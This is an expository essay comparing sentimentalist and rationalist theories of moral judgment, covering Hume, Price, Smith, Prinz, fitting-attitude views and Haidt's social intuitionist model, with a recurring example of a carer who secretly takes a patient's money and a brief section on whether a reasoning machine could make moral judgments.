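# Sentimentalist and Rationalist Accounts of Human Moral Judgment

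## What sentimentalists and rationalists disagree about

Moral sentimentalism and moral rationalism are two families of theories about how people come to regard acts as right or wrong. Sentimentalists hold that affect is essential to moral judgment, whether as its cause, as part of its content, or as a condition of learning to make such judgments. Rationalists, in the psychological sense used here, hold that moral judgment is essentially a product of reasoning and that feelings accompany or assist it. British philosophers debated this in the eighteenth century, and psychologists took up much of the debate in the twentieth, adding evidence from experiments, brain scans and clinical cases.

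Suppose a carer takes money from a forgetful patient who will never notice. Most people who hear this will think it wrong, probably before they have had time to deliberate. To reach that verdict, they have to work out things the story leaves unstated: that the money belonged to the patient, that the carer knew this, and that her job gave her the patient's trust. They probably also feel some anger at the carer or pity for the patient. The patient will never feel the loss, which rules out the easiest explanation of the verdict. Sentimentalists and rationalists can both accept all of this. They disagree about whether the inferences or the feelings explain the verdict, and "explain" can mean several different things here.

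A *moral judgment* is a verdict that an act, person or practice is right, wrong, good or bad, whether or not anyone voices it or acts on it. In the carer case, one might judge that the act was wrong, and also that the carer deserves blame and that she is a dishonest person. Kauppinen (2022), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality*, distinguishes these kinds of verdict and suggests that emotion may play a different part in each.

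*Affect* covers feelings and emotions with a positive or negative tone, including the bodily changes and urges to act that come with them. Anger at the carer is an *integral* emotion because it is about the act being judged. If disgust at a foul smell in the room makes the hearer judge her more harshly, that disgust is *incidental* because the smell has nothing to do with her.

*Reasoning* means moving, consciously or unconsciously, from information to a conclusion that the information supports or seems to support. An *intuition* is a judgment that comes to mind without awareness of the steps behind it, and it need not be an emotion. *Moral competence* means making appropriate moral judgments because of morally relevant considerations, in new cases as well as familiar ones. Someone who condemns the carer only because she always responds to the words "takes money" with condemnation reaches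 the right verdict without moral competence, since she would also condemn a carer who takes money to the bank at the patient's request.

### Four claims under two names

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) sorts sentimentalist views by the question they answer: what explains moral thoughts, what such thoughts consist in, what makes them true, and how people can justify them. It treats the answers as logically independent. This report sets aside the question of truth for now and divides the question of explanation in two, because what causes a person's moral judgment today may differ from what the person needed to learn to make one. That leaves a causal, a developmental, a constitutive and a justificatory claim, each with a sentimentalist and a rationalist version.

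The *causal* claim concerns what produces a verdict now. A sentimentalist says that the hearer's anger at the carer comes first and leads to the verdict. A rationalist says that the hearer infers wrongdoing from the facts about ownership, knowledge and trust, and that the anger either follows the inference or helps it along. Sentimentalists can accept that inference occurs because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people may first reason about the non-moral facts, consciously or not, and still need an emotion to get from those facts to a moral verdict. Evidence that hearers work out the carer's intentions before they condemn her would therefore fit both accounts, which disagree about how hearers get from such facts to the verdict.

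The *developmental* claim concerns what a person must have in order to learn to judge. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a clear sentimentalist version by the philosopher Shaun Nichols. Some of the many rules children learn prohibit acts that already upset them, such as hurting someone. Nichols hypothesizes that people come to see breaking these "affect-backed" rules as wrong even if an authority permits it. (Psychologists test for this with the moral/conventional task, which asks, for instance, whether hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it.) Once people have learned the rule, they can judge by applying it, without feeling anything at the time.

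A member of a disciplinary panel who reads the carer's file late in the day, after forty others, might feel nothing and still condemn the act at once. She would be a counterexample to the view that a present feeling causes every moral verdict, but not to Nichols's view, because he can trace her rule back to feelings she had as a child. Rationalists can also explain her verdict. May and Kumar (2018) note in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion* that emotion might shape the capacity for moral reasoning in childhood and then play no role in its mature use. On that picture, developmental sentimentalism and causal rationalism can both be right about her.

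The *constitutive* claim concerns what kind of mental state the verdict is. Thinking that the carer did wrong might be a belief, like thinking that Pluto is a planet, or it might be closer to being against something. On the crudest sentimentalist proposal, someone who says "the carer did wrong" is reporting her own disapproval. But if Ann says this and Beth denies it, each may be reporting her own feelings accurately, in which case they have not contradicted each other, though they plainly disagree. Expressivists answer that Ann *expresses* disapproval without reporting it, just as someone who says "the sun is shining" expresses a belief about the weather without reporting that she has it. They must then explain, without the usual appeal to truth, why Ann's remark is incompatible with Beth's.

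A third option, which Kauppinen also describes, is that to judge an act wrong is to believe that it *merits* a negative emotional response. The panel member can believe that the carer's act merits anger without feeling any. So a sentimentalist about the nature of moral judgment need not hold that every moral judgment involves a feeling, and an experiment that fails to find the feeling does not refute this version.

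The *justificatory* claim is about what warrants the verdict. Rationalists tend to say that people can know general principles, such as that exploiting another's trust is wrong, by thinking, much as they know mathematical truths. Sentimentalists give suitable emotions a central place in moral justification or understanding. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* defends an account on which emotional experiences give people a grasp of particular moral truths, and emotional dispositions give them a grasp of principles. It presents this account as more basic than the rationalist one but compatible with it.

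An account of what causes moral judgments does not settle what justifies them. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who helped revive sentimentalism in his field, argues in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that moral reasoning rarely causes moral judgment directly, but he stresses that he is describing how people judge, not recommending it. He cites work by Jonathan Baron showing that people who follow their moral intuitions can bring about disastrous results in public policy. A hearer could be a sentimentalist about causes and a rationalist about justification. She could accept Haidt's psychology and admit that anger produced her verdict on the carer, but still maintain that whether the verdict is justified depends on an argument about trust and ownership.

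Claims about what causes moral judgments can bear on whether those judgments are justified. Some philosophers argue that the influence of emotion undermines the justification of moral beliefs because evolution shaped human emotions to promote survival and reproduction, not to detect moral truths. But this argument depends on the premise about evolution, since finding that a feeling caused a judgment does not by itself undermine the judgment's justification.

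### Fast is not emotional, and reasoned is not conscious

People often condemn the carer quickly, but speed is only weak evidence of feeling. Psychologists commonly distinguish automatic processes, which are quick and make us aware only of their results, from controlled ones, which are slow, effortful and conscious. Estimating how far away a car is and knowing that seven times eight is fifty-six are both automatic, and neither is emotional in any interesting sense. Kauppinen accordingly describes automatic processes as only "often" affective, and Haidt himself insists that the contrast between intuition and reasoning is not the contrast between emotion and cognition. He does, however, define *moral* intuition as having an affective element, a sense of good or bad, like or dislike. Whether every quick moral verdict has this element is an open question, and the definition used here does not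 settle it.

Reasoning can also be quick and unconscious. May and Kumar give the example of someone who resolved ten days ago to avoid Mr. Williams, sees him in the lobby and jumps behind a wall. The jump makes sense only given the earlier resolution and the recognition of Mr. Williams, yet nobody in that position recites the steps. Something similar may happen when someone hears about the carer. If she instead picks up the patient's banknotes honestly believing they are her own, the hearer's verdict softens immediately. The hearer has registered the difference between theft and mistake and drawn a different conclusion. That the hearer noticed no reasoning is a poor reason to conclude that none could have taken place.

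Haidt defines moral reasoning as conscious mental activity. The dispute over this definition is partly verbal, but it affects how much the evidence counts against rationalism. If reasoning must be conscious, evidence that people reach moral verdicts before they deliberate counts directly against rationalism. If reasoning can be unconscious, the same evidence counts only against rationalists who think conscious reasoning produces those verdicts. May and Kumar object that the conscious-only definition unfairly favors sentimentalism. They are equally wary of counting all information processing as reasoning. Emotions also process information (fear registers a threat), so that definition would make rationalism true regardless of the evidence.

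The philosopher Joshua May tries to take a middle position. In *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*, he defines inference as forming beliefs on the basis of other beliefs or belief-like states. Inference takes more than one thought triggering another by association, but it does not require awareness that the evidence supports the conclusion. May concedes that nobody has a complete analysis of "on the basis of". This is a weakness, because the difference between unconscious reasoning and a well-trained emotional reaction depends on what that phrase means. May and Kumar accept that the line between unconscious reasoning about motives and emotionally charged information processing is at best fine, and that existing evidence may be too coarse to show which is at work.

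Sentimentalists and rationalists still disagree about whether moral judgment needs feelings in a way that judgments about geography or geometry do not. May takes the traditional sentimentalist to say that it does, because a person can accept that Tehran is the capital of Iran without feeling anything about it, but cannot truly judge an injustice wrong without compassion or indignation playing some part. May predicts instead that twinges of affect assist thinking of every kind and that morality is not special in this respect. Evidence could bear on this disagreement even if the boundary between reason and emotion is blurred.

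### How the argument developed

Early rationalists and sentimentalists disagreed about where morality originates. Ralph Cudworth, Samuel Clarke and John Balguy held that it originates in reason alone, while the Earl of Shaftesbury, Francis Hutcheson and David Hume held that it originates at least partly in sentiment. The sentimentalist view therefore leaves plenty of room for reason, but the rationalist view rules out sentiment as a source. Gill (2007) notes in *Moral rationalism vs. Moral sentimentalism* that rationalists liked to compare morality to mathematics, and sentimentalists to beauty. *The British Rationalists and Reid* (2023) recounts that Hutcheson, Hume and Adam Smith were writing against Clarke's generation, and that Richard Price joined the rationalist side later.

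Shaftesbury thought that people can reflect on their own motives and like or dislike them, a capacity he called a sense of right and wrong. In his view, a dog can be kind but not virtuous, because it cannot reflect on its kindness. Hutcheson described the moral sense as a faculty that responds to actions before any thought of personal advantage. He argued for it largely by elimination, claiming that neither self-interest nor self-evidence could explain which actions people approve of. Hume wanted to explain the moral sense by simpler mechanisms, mainly the sharing of other people's feelings. Kant answered him in 1785 with an ethics based on the demands of rationality. In Haidt's estimate, Kant has had much more influence than Hume on modern moral philosophers.

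Psychologists at first gave reasoning little role in moral judgment. Freud traced judgments to unconscious motives that people then rationalise, and the behaviourists explained moral behaviour by reward and punishment. This changed with Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how children and adults reason about dilemmas and whose approach dominated moral psychology into the 1980s. Kohlberg stated explicitly that he meant conscious reasoning in ordinary moral language.

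By then research on emotion was reviving. In 1980 Robert Zajonc argued that quick evaluations of like and dislike precede and influence deliberate thought. According to Haidt's *The New Synthesis in Moral Psychology*, work on morality and emotion grew steadily relative to other topics in psychology through the 1980s and 1990s, then very rapidly in the five years or so before 2007. Two publications from 2001 came at the start of this rapid growth: Haidt's social intuitionist model, in which intuition usually comes before reasoning, and a brain-imaging study of moral dilemmas by Joshua Greene and colleagues.

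Haidt was arguing against Kohlberg's view that people reach moral judgments through conscious reasoning, and much of his evidence concerns what people can and cannot say about their verdicts. Clarke's earlier claim that reason is the source of moral distinctions does not depend on anyone deliberating aloud. Later rationalists, including May, have used this difference to defend a role for unconscious inference in moral judgment. Kauppinen reports no consensus on how much affect influences moral judgment, only that the influence is larger than many used to think.

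### A machine that reasons

May illustrates the dispute by imagining a company that wants to build androids that know ethics as well as mathematics. Sentimentalists, he says, would typically regard such a machine's moral judgments as derivative, in the way that a person blind from birth can know that ripe bananas are yellow only by relying on people who have seen them. Rationalists expect no such dependence, because they hold that emotions are not necessary for having moral concepts. But May does not think reasoning alone would be enough, since an android with no behaviour, goals or desires would probably fall short of full moral judgment. He expects an android to learn morality if it lives among other social creatures and can read their minds, work out consequences and recognise which acts break which rules.

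Haidt describes reasoning as something that could run on any rule-following organism or machine, and intuition as dependent on the brain and body that house it. If he is right, a machine trained only to solve problems with checkable answers would acquire reasoning, the part of human moral thinking that he says seldom produces moral judgments.

How much this would matter depends on which sentimentalist claim is true. If feeling merely happens to cause human verdicts, a machine that feels nothing could reach the same verdict on the carer by another route. If feeling is part of what a moral judgment is, the machine's output would not be a moral judgment, however accurate. If sound moral warrant requires emotion, the machine might be right about the carer, but its warrant would have to come from people. The developmental claim raises the most practical worry because it concerns competence. A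 system that never had the feelings from which people learn might judge the familiar theft correctly and get a new case wrong, unless it can get enough of that learning from what people have written and said about right and wrong.

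## Hume's account of how feeling yields a moral verdict

David Hume argued for sentimentalism in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) and again, with more concessions to reason, in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Both works argue that reason alone cannot produce moral judgments and offer an account of how feeling does. Someone could accept the argument about reason and still doubt Hume's account of feeling.

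### Moral judgments move people

Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the section that opens his discussion of morals in the *Treatise*, starts from the fact that moral opinions affect conduct. The argument is short:

1. Moral judgments influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone never influences what people feel or do.
3. So moral judgments do not come from reason alone.

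He supports the first premise by appealing to common experience. People hold back from acts they think unjust, and nobody would bother to teach morality if it made no difference to behaviour. For the second, he says that we use reasoning to find out what is true or false, and that desires and actions are neither. The carer's wish for the money does not represent the world as being a certain way, so no discovery could show it to be false. She can still learn by reasoning that the money is in the drawer or that the patient will not notice, but these discoveries affect what she does only because she already wants the money.

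In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to the *Enquiry*, Hume adds an argument from ultimate ends. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to stay healthy, and if asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If someone then asks why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. Reasons for wanting things have to stop somewhere, and Hume thinks they stop at things people want because of how they are disposed to feel.

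How much the influence argument proves depends on how one reads its first premise. A belief about train times influences people who want to travel, and the belief that an act is wrong might likewise influence only people who already want to do right. Beliefs that come from reason alone could have that sort of influence. Hume therefore needs the stronger claim that moral judgments move people by themselves. This allows for a carer who thinks the theft wrong and steals anyway, since her desire for the money may be stronger. But a carer who sincerely thought it wrong and felt no reluctance whatever would be a counterexample, unless Hume could show that she did not really judge it wrong. (The evidence on psychopathy bears on whether there are such people.)

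The rationalist Richard Price, writing in 1758, attacked the second premise, that reason is inert. He thought it inconceivable that someone could be aware that she ought to do something and remain uninfluenced, so for him recognising a duty is already a motive. Hume had conceded that denying this premise was the only way to escape his conclusion. Hume's best answer to Price is that knowing what virtue requires differs from wanting to do it. Anyone who says that moral truths bind every rational mind has to show that knowing them necessarily moves every such mind, but on Hume's view people learn what causes what only from experience. This answer puts the burden of proof on Price without showing that he is wrong. A more modest rationalist could claim only that recognising a wrong does in fact move human beings. Hume would then ask why it moves them, and he would expect the answer to involve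 a sentiment.

### Where the wrongness is

Hume's other main argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* labels "divide and conquer", works by elimination. He says people use their understanding only to compare ideas and discover relations between them, as in geometry, or to infer matters of fact. If they discovered vice by the understanding, vice would have to be either such a relation or a matter of fact.

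Hume considers whether wickedness could be a relation. He recognises four relations that can be proved: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions of quantity or number. All four hold between lifeless objects as well as between people. He imagines an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops and kills the parent tree. The sapling destroys the tree that produced it, just as a murderer might kill his own parent, yet nobody thinks the sapling has done wrong. Since the relations are the same in both cases but only the murder is wicked, Hume concludes that the wickedness does not lie in the relations.

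The obvious reply is that the murderer, unlike the sapling, chose to kill. Hume answers that the will only causes the murder and does not change the relations between killer and victim. I think most rationalists would object that he counts only the relations that trees can have, and so leaves out others, such as a murderer's knowledge that his victim is his parent and trusts him.

The *Enquiry* has a better example because it compares relations between minds. An ungrateful person returns ill will for good will, and these two attitudes are contrary. Someone who returns good will for ill will produces the same contrariety, but people praise her for it. A rationalist can reply that the wrong lies specifically in returning bad for good. Hume can then ask what makes that relation wrong, apart from people's dislike of it.

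Hume also denies that vice is a matter of fact we can find in the act itself. If we examine a wilful murder from every side, he argues, we find motives, intentions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. We find the vice only when we look within ourselves and find a feeling of disapproval. Likewise, an investigator could establish that the patient forgot things, that the carer counted on this and that she spent the money on herself, without finding the wrongness as a further fact. Hume compares vice to colours and sounds, which the philosophers of his day took to be perceptions in the mind. He also observes that writers on morals slide from "is" to "ought" without explaining how the facts yield the duty.

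Price thought Hume's list of what the understanding can do was incomplete. He held that the understanding is a source of new simple ideas, and that people use it to perceive right and wrong directly. Hume had anticipated something like this, and said he could not refute a relation that nobody had specified. But if wrongness is simple, nobody can specify it by breaking it down into parts. Hume is in a similar position, since he says moral approval is a particular kind of pleasure and identifies that kind mainly by the circumstances in which it arises.

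Hume writes that someone who calls an act vicious means only that contemplating it gives her a feeling of blame. This is the crude proposal that left Ann and Beth unable to contradict each other, and Thomas Reid objected to it on similar grounds in 1788. He pointed out that one can contradict "the carer did wrong" without insulting anybody, but that contradicting "her conduct gave me an unpleasant feeling" suggests the speaker is lying. Reid concluded that approval and disapproval include a real judgment about the conduct. His objection succeeds against Hume's statement about meaning, but Hume can say more in reply by drawing on his account of how people correct their feelings.

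### From another person's distress to a verdict

In *Of the General Principles of Morals*, the opening section of the *Enquiry*, Hume grants that much reasoning often has to come before feeling, which supplies only the "final sentence". Nobody can tell whether a killer is guilty without knowing who attacked whom. Guilt also depends on what the killer knew, since Oedipus did not know that the man he killed was his father, whereas Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother. Reasoning also shows what a character trait usually leads to, and working out the effects of laws and institutions may take long inquiry.

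For Hume, though, moral deliberation ends differently from geometrical reasoning. A geometer works out an unknown relation from those she knows, whereas a hearer who already knows everything about the carer has no further fact to discover and responds with a feeling.

Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a later section of the *Treatise*, explains where this feeling comes from. It is easiest to follow with a version of the carer case in which the patient finds his wallet empty and weeps:

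1. The hearer perceives signs of what the patient feels. Nobody perceives another person's feeling directly. She infers it from its effects, such as tears or a shaking voice, or from its causes. Hume says that watching the preparations for surgery, with the irons heating, would fill him with pity and terror before the operation began.
2. Sympathy turns her idea of his distress into distress of her own. By "sympathy" Hume means the passing of a feeling from one person to another, which he compares to the way one vibrating string sets another in motion. An idea of a feeling can become so lively that it turns into the feeling itself.
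3. She corrects for her own position. If the carer is her sister, or the patient is a stranger in another country, she sets this aside and considers how such a person affects those who deal with her.
4. Seen in this way, the carer's character gives her a distinctive kind of displeasure, which is her disapproval.

The fourth step concerns the carer's character because Hume thinks that acts matter morally only as signs of lasting traits. This step also makes his view constitutive as well as causal. He says that in feeling displeasure at a character, people already disapprove of it, rather than inferring from the displeasure that the character is vicious.

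Hume does not count every pleasure or displeasure as a moral feeling. Good wine and good music both please us, but we don't call the wine harmonious, and we may respect an enemy's good qualities even when they harm us. Hume adds that moral feelings are often so gentle that people mistake them for thoughts. This would explain why the panel member who condemned the carer at the end of a long day noticed no feeling. It also makes his theory harder to test, because a report of feeling nothing is then only weak evidence against it.

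### Whether the correction is already reasoning

Hume needs the third step because sympathy is partial. People feel more for acquaintances than for strangers, yet they esteem the same qualities in China as in England. A diligent servant may arouse more affection than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, but nobody concludes that the servant is more admirable. If people judged from their own positions, they would constantly contradict one another, and would contradict themselves whenever their positions changed. So they settle on what Hume calls general points of view. Similarly, a beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody says that it has become less beautiful.

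To a rationalist, this correction looks like reasoning. The hearer notices that her own position distorts her response, works out how the carer would strike someone differently placed, and adjusts her verdict. Hume even admits that feelings often don't change to match the verdict. He says experience teaches people to correct their sentiments, or at least their language when the sentiments persist. When people blame an ancient bad act as much as one committed nearby, he explains, they mean that the ancient act would arouse equally strong disapproval if it were as close. This is a belief about what they would feel, and they can reach it by inference.

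The *Enquiry* gives another argument for the rationalist side. People reason about whether an action was just, but not about whether a person is beautiful. A defendant at a trial first denies the alleged facts, then argues that the acts would be lawful even if the facts were true. Everyone agrees that the understanding deals with the first question, so it would be odd if a different faculty dealt with the second. Hume replies that morality resembles the fine arts, where argument can correct a false taste and people often have to reason a good deal before they feel the proper sentiment.

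He also says that what people call "reason", when it opposes a passion, is itself a calm and general passion. This answer to the charge is little more than relabelling. His better reply is that a correction needs something to correct. A person standing at twenty paces can work out how a face would look close up, but the pleasure it would give is still what makes it beautiful. If nobody took pleasure or displeasure in anyone's character from any viewpoint, adopting a common viewpoint would yield no verdict. Accordingly, in *Why Utility pleases*, another section of the *Enquiry*, Hume claims that someone unmoved by human happiness and misery would be equally indifferent to virtue and vice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his account, people correct their responses to avoid contradicting one another, without aiming at any standard independent of those responses.

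This keeps feeling as the source of the standard, and it gives Hume an answer to Reid. If "the carer did wrong" is about how the carer would strike anyone who took up the general point of view, the speaker is no longer merely reporting on herself, and a second speaker can contradict what she says. But Hume can then no longer hold that every verdict is a feeling the judge has at the time, since at least some verdicts seem to be beliefs about feelings.

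### When the patient never notices

Secret theft is a problem for any theory that explains an act's wrongness by its effect on someone. Hume used it against the rationalist William Wollaston, who had traced all guilt to the false beliefs that actions produce. Without naming Wollaston, Hume objected that on this theory a thief who climbed in by a ladder and escaped notice would be innocent. A defender might say that the thief, by using the goods as his own, falsely declares that they are his. But this reply assumes that people have property rights, which are part of the morality that Wollaston wanted to explain.

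Hume's own theory faces a similar problem. People condemn the carer in the original case even though the patient never learns of the theft, and so shows no signs of distress and feels none that the hearer could share.

Hume discusses the corresponding difficulty about virtue, that people still esteem a generous man in a dungeon, where he can help nobody, because "virtue in rags is still virtue". He explains that the imagination passes from a cause to its usual effect even when something prevents the effect. A well-planned house pleases people who know that nobody will ever live in it, and a building that seems about to topple is ugly even to someone sure that it is sound. In the same way, a readiness to take from one's dependents usually causes misery, and the hearer imagines the misery that this patient happens to escape. Hume grants that people feel more strongly when the effect is real,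 but they do not think the character any better or worse for it, because they try to separate disposition from luck.

This works if hearers are judging a general disposition. But suppose the carer steals only when the owner will never feel the loss. Such a narrow disposition does not usually cause misery. Hume could answer that the imagination follows general rules about theft and ignores the exception. A rationalist would say that applying a general rule to a case is reasoning, and Hume would reply that the rule works by habit, without any belief that harm will follow. The carer case alone does not seem enough to show which of them is right.

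Because the carer steals from the patient, Hume can also appeal to his theory of justice. He regards property as a human convention that benefits society as a whole, even though a single just act may do harm, as when a judge has to take from a poor man and give to a rich one. If the carer is poor and the patient will never miss the money, sympathy with the two of them might favour her. Hume thinks that people condemn injustice out of sympathy with everyone who relies on the convention, so they do not need to find distress in this particular patient. But a theft that stays secret does not weaken the convention either, so here too the hearer must be responding to the kind of act the carer performed and not to its results.

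### Smith's impartial spectator

Adam Smith changed the account of sympathy in a way that helps with the patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith holds that the hearer sympathises by imagining herself in the other person's position. She compares what she would feel there with what the other person seems to feel, and if the two agree, she notices the agreement with pleasure. That pleasure is her approval of his feeling. Her judgment of blame depends on whether she shares the resentment of the people the act affected and whether she can enter into the agent's motives.

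Taken strictly, this has the same problem as Hume's theory, because the patient feels no resentment for the hearer to share. But imagining oneself in someone's place can produce a feeling that the other person lacks. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith describes a man who has lost his reason and laughs and sings, unaware of his misery. Onlookers pity him because they imagine how they would feel in his condition if they could still judge it. Similarly, the hearer can resent the theft on the patient's behalf. She can consider what this patient would feel if he understood, whereas on Hume's account she has to think about the misery that such carers usually cause.

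Smith recognises that people's imaginations are biased, and he holds that resentment is proper when every impartial spectator would entirely sympathise with it. He also uses the impartial spectator to explain conscience. Because people want others' sympathy, they learn to moderate their passions to a level that an informed and impartial spectator could share. The carer might therefore feel guilty even though nobody knows what she did. The charge against Hume applies to Smith too, since working out what such a spectator would feel takes thought. Smith can reply, as Hume does, that this thinking identifies which feelings count but does not replace them.

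### Prinz and the step from cause to constitution

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, who calls himself "a good old-fashioned sentimentalist", returns to the simplest version of Hume's view. For Prinz, judging that the carer did wrong consists in a negative feeling toward what she did. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, reconstructs his argument:

1. Emotions are necessary for moral judgment.
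2. Emotions are sufficient for moral judgment.
3. If emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment, moral judgments consist of emotions.
4. So moral judgments consist of emotions.

Prinz argues that emotion is both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment. He supports the first claim with studies of people with emotional impairments. For the second, he cites experiments that induce disgust and other emotions, and Haidt's interviews with people who condemned an act but could not defend the verdict. Eggers disputes much of this evidence and argues that the conclusion would not follow even if the evidence were good.

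The claim that emotions are sufficient for moral judgment can be strong or weak. In the strong sense, a person cannot have certain emotions without making a moral judgment. Eggers thinks Prinz can defend at most a much weaker claim, that emotions can alter moral judgments in combination with other causes. This weaker claim leaves open whether moral judgments are beliefs or feelings. Fear, for example, can alter a traveller's estimate of the chance of a plane crash, but the estimate is still a belief. Emotions might also be necessary for moral judgment, for instance because people with severe emotional impairments cannot fully understand what makes others suffer, but that would not settle the question either.

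Prinz presents his third premise, that constitution best explains the other two claims, as an explanatory claim and not as a truth of logic. Eggers objects that if an emotion causes a verdict, the verdict must be something other than that emotion. Prinz could reply that an incidental emotion feeds an integral one, so that disgust at a drink strengthens the anger at the carer that constitutes the verdict. But he would need independent evidence that the verdict is an emotion, because a feeling can affect a belief just as easily. His own summary of the experiments hardly helps him, because he writes that people asked for a moral evaluation look inward and report how strongly they feel, which sounds like using a feeling as evidence for a belief.

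The evidence also involves several emotions. Prinz reports that disgust makes crimes against nature seem worse, that anger does the same for crimes against persons, and that happiness strengthens positive verdicts. He would therefore have to say that a moral judgment is disgust in one case, anger in another and happiness in a third, and explain why anger at a jammed drawer is not a moral judgment. Psychologists usually attribute the clinical cases to a lack of empathy or compassion, but Prinz denies that moral judgment is closely tied to empathy. So the emotions that seem necessary for moral judgment are different from those that seem to alter verdicts.

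These objections defeat the inference but do not show that its conclusion is false. They leave Prinz's theory no better supported than the theory that verdicts are beliefs influenced by emotions, and the belief theory can more easily account for a panel member who feels nothing. Hanno Sauer, who uses the same argument, more cautiously identifies moral judgments with "educated intuitions", emotional responses that the person could endorse on reflection if fully informed and rational. This separates moral judgment from mere dislike. But Eggers points out that if the test is whether the response survives later reflection, people who condemn the carer for the first time cannot yet know whether they have made a moral judgment.

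### Judging that an emotion is merited

Fitting-attitude theories propose that to judge an act wrong is to believe that it merits an emotion such as anger. This fits the case of the patient who never notices, since an act can merit anger that nobody feels. It also resembles Hume's account of blaming distant acts, except that Hume's corrected verdicts concern what people *would* feel from a common point of view, while a judgment of merit concerns what it is appropriate to feel. Even if everyone who took up the common point of view would despise beggars, one could still ask whether beggars merit contempt.

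Defenders of these theories then have to explain merit. If they say the carer's act merits anger because it is wrong, they have explained wrongness in terms of itself. They also have to distinguish reasons that make anger fitting from other reasons to be angry or stay calm. The patient's family might have good reason to stay calm for his sake, but the theft would still merit just as much anger. People who disagree about whether anger is merited will cite the patient's trust and the carer's knowledge, much as rationalists would expect.

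Eggers therefore counts such views as rationalist, although many philosophers call them "neosentimentalist". On his reading, both sides in the eighteenth century accepted that reason and feeling contribute to moral judgment, but disagreed about whether the judgment itself is a belief or a feeling. Views on which moral judgments are about merited anger treat them as beliefs. He favours a related theory, on which moral judgments are beliefs about whether certain overriding desires are justifiable. A sentimentalist can respond that these beliefs differ from beliefs about geography, because nobody could understand them without understanding the emotions they concern. The dispute then depends largely on whether someone who had never felt anger could understand what it is for an act to merit it.

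## Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt turned the causal part of Hume's view into a psychological model. In *Moral Psychology*, an annotated list of his publications, he compares moral judgments to aesthetic ones, saying that people make both quickly and intuitively, and make up reasons afterwards if someone asks for them. In The Believer's *An Interview with Jonathan Haidt*, he adds that people generally don't ask each other to justify aesthetic judgments, but they do have to justify moral ones. On this view, people use moral reasoning to influence one another, even if it seldom produces their own verdicts.

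### Six links

Haidt describes six processes, which he calls links, by which people form moral judgments or pass them on. Suppose Ann hears about the carer who took money from a forgetful patient, and then tells her friend Beth.

1. *Intuitive judgment.* The thought that the carer did wrong comes to Ann at once, with some negative feeling attached. She is not aware of having worked anything out.
2. *Post hoc reasoning.* Beth asks what was so bad about it, since the patient will never notice. Ann now searches for arguments for a verdict she already holds. She says that he will run short of money, remembers that he won't, and then says that patients have to be able to trust their carers.
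3. *Reasoned persuasion.* Ann puts her arguments to Beth. Haidt thinks that when such arguments work, they do so by triggering a new intuition in the listener and not by compelling her logically. Asking Beth to imagine that the patient was her father may therefore achieve more than a definition of theft.
4. *Social persuasion.* Beth likes Ann, and knowing that Ann disapproves is enough to make her think worse of the carer, even if Ann gives no argument. Haidt means that Beth's private opinion often changes, and not only what she says.
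5. *Reasoned judgment.* Suppose Beth's first intuition was that the carer did nothing very bad. She might reason that the patient never agreed to part with the money, that taking money without agreement is theft, and that the carer therefore did wrong. If her first intuition was strong, Haidt expects it to persist underneath the verdict she now states.
6. *Private reflection.* Beth imagines being the patient, then imagines being a badly paid carer, and has a different intuition each time. She either goes with the stronger one or applies a rule to choose between them.

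Haidt thinks that intuition, post hoc reasoning and the two kinds of persuasion make up most of moral judgment. He expects reasoned judgment to be rare and to occur mainly when the initial intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. He suggests that the ability to reason to a verdict against one's own intuition may be common only among philosophers. He also expects people to reflect privately only occasionally, when their intuitions conflict. For example, abortion may seem wrong to people when they think about the fetus but right when they think about the woman.

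If Beth were a friend of the carer, she would have a motive to resist Ann's verdict, and the two would trade arguments, each trying to change how the other sees the carer. Haidt expects them to converge if at least one began without a strong intuition, but if both began with strong and opposite intuitions, arguing may drive them further apart. He blames the bitterness of many moral disputes on two illusions. Each side believes its own arguments produced its verdict, and each expects to change the other side's mind by refuting its arguments.

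Haidt insists that the model is not anti-rationalist. Four of the six links involve reasoning, and he thinks that reasoned persuasion, reasoned judgment and private reflection all affect what people judge. He does deny that people often change their own verdicts by reasoning in private. But rationalists can draw on his account of persuasion. If Ann points out that the carer was counting on the patient's bad memory, and Beth then condemns the carer more severely, Beth has responded to a morally relevant fact. Haidt classes her response as an intuition because she was not aware of any steps of reasoning.

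### Why Haidt doubts that reasoning causes judgment

Haidt gives four reasons for his view. Much of the evidence comes from research outside morality, so he offers the model as a plausible alternative rather than as an established fact.

Haidt begins with evidence that people evaluate many things automatically. They register words, faces and photographs of animals as good or bad within a quarter of a second. After watching a stranger for as little as five seconds, they form almost the same impression as they do after watching for much longer. Haidt infers that moral judgments of other people usually arise in the same way. He thinks psychologists missed this because they relied on formal interviews, in which a stranger challenges every answer and so forces people to reason more than they normally would.

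He also argues that people reason like lawyers defending a client. When people expect to discuss an issue with someone whose opinion they know, they shift their own opinion towards it beforehand. In an experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, students with strong views on the death penalty uncritically accepted research that supported them and found fault with research that didn't. Haidt grants that people may reason objectively when they have enough time, want to be accurate, and have no verdict to defend and nobody to please. He thinks gossip and argument rarely meet these conditions.

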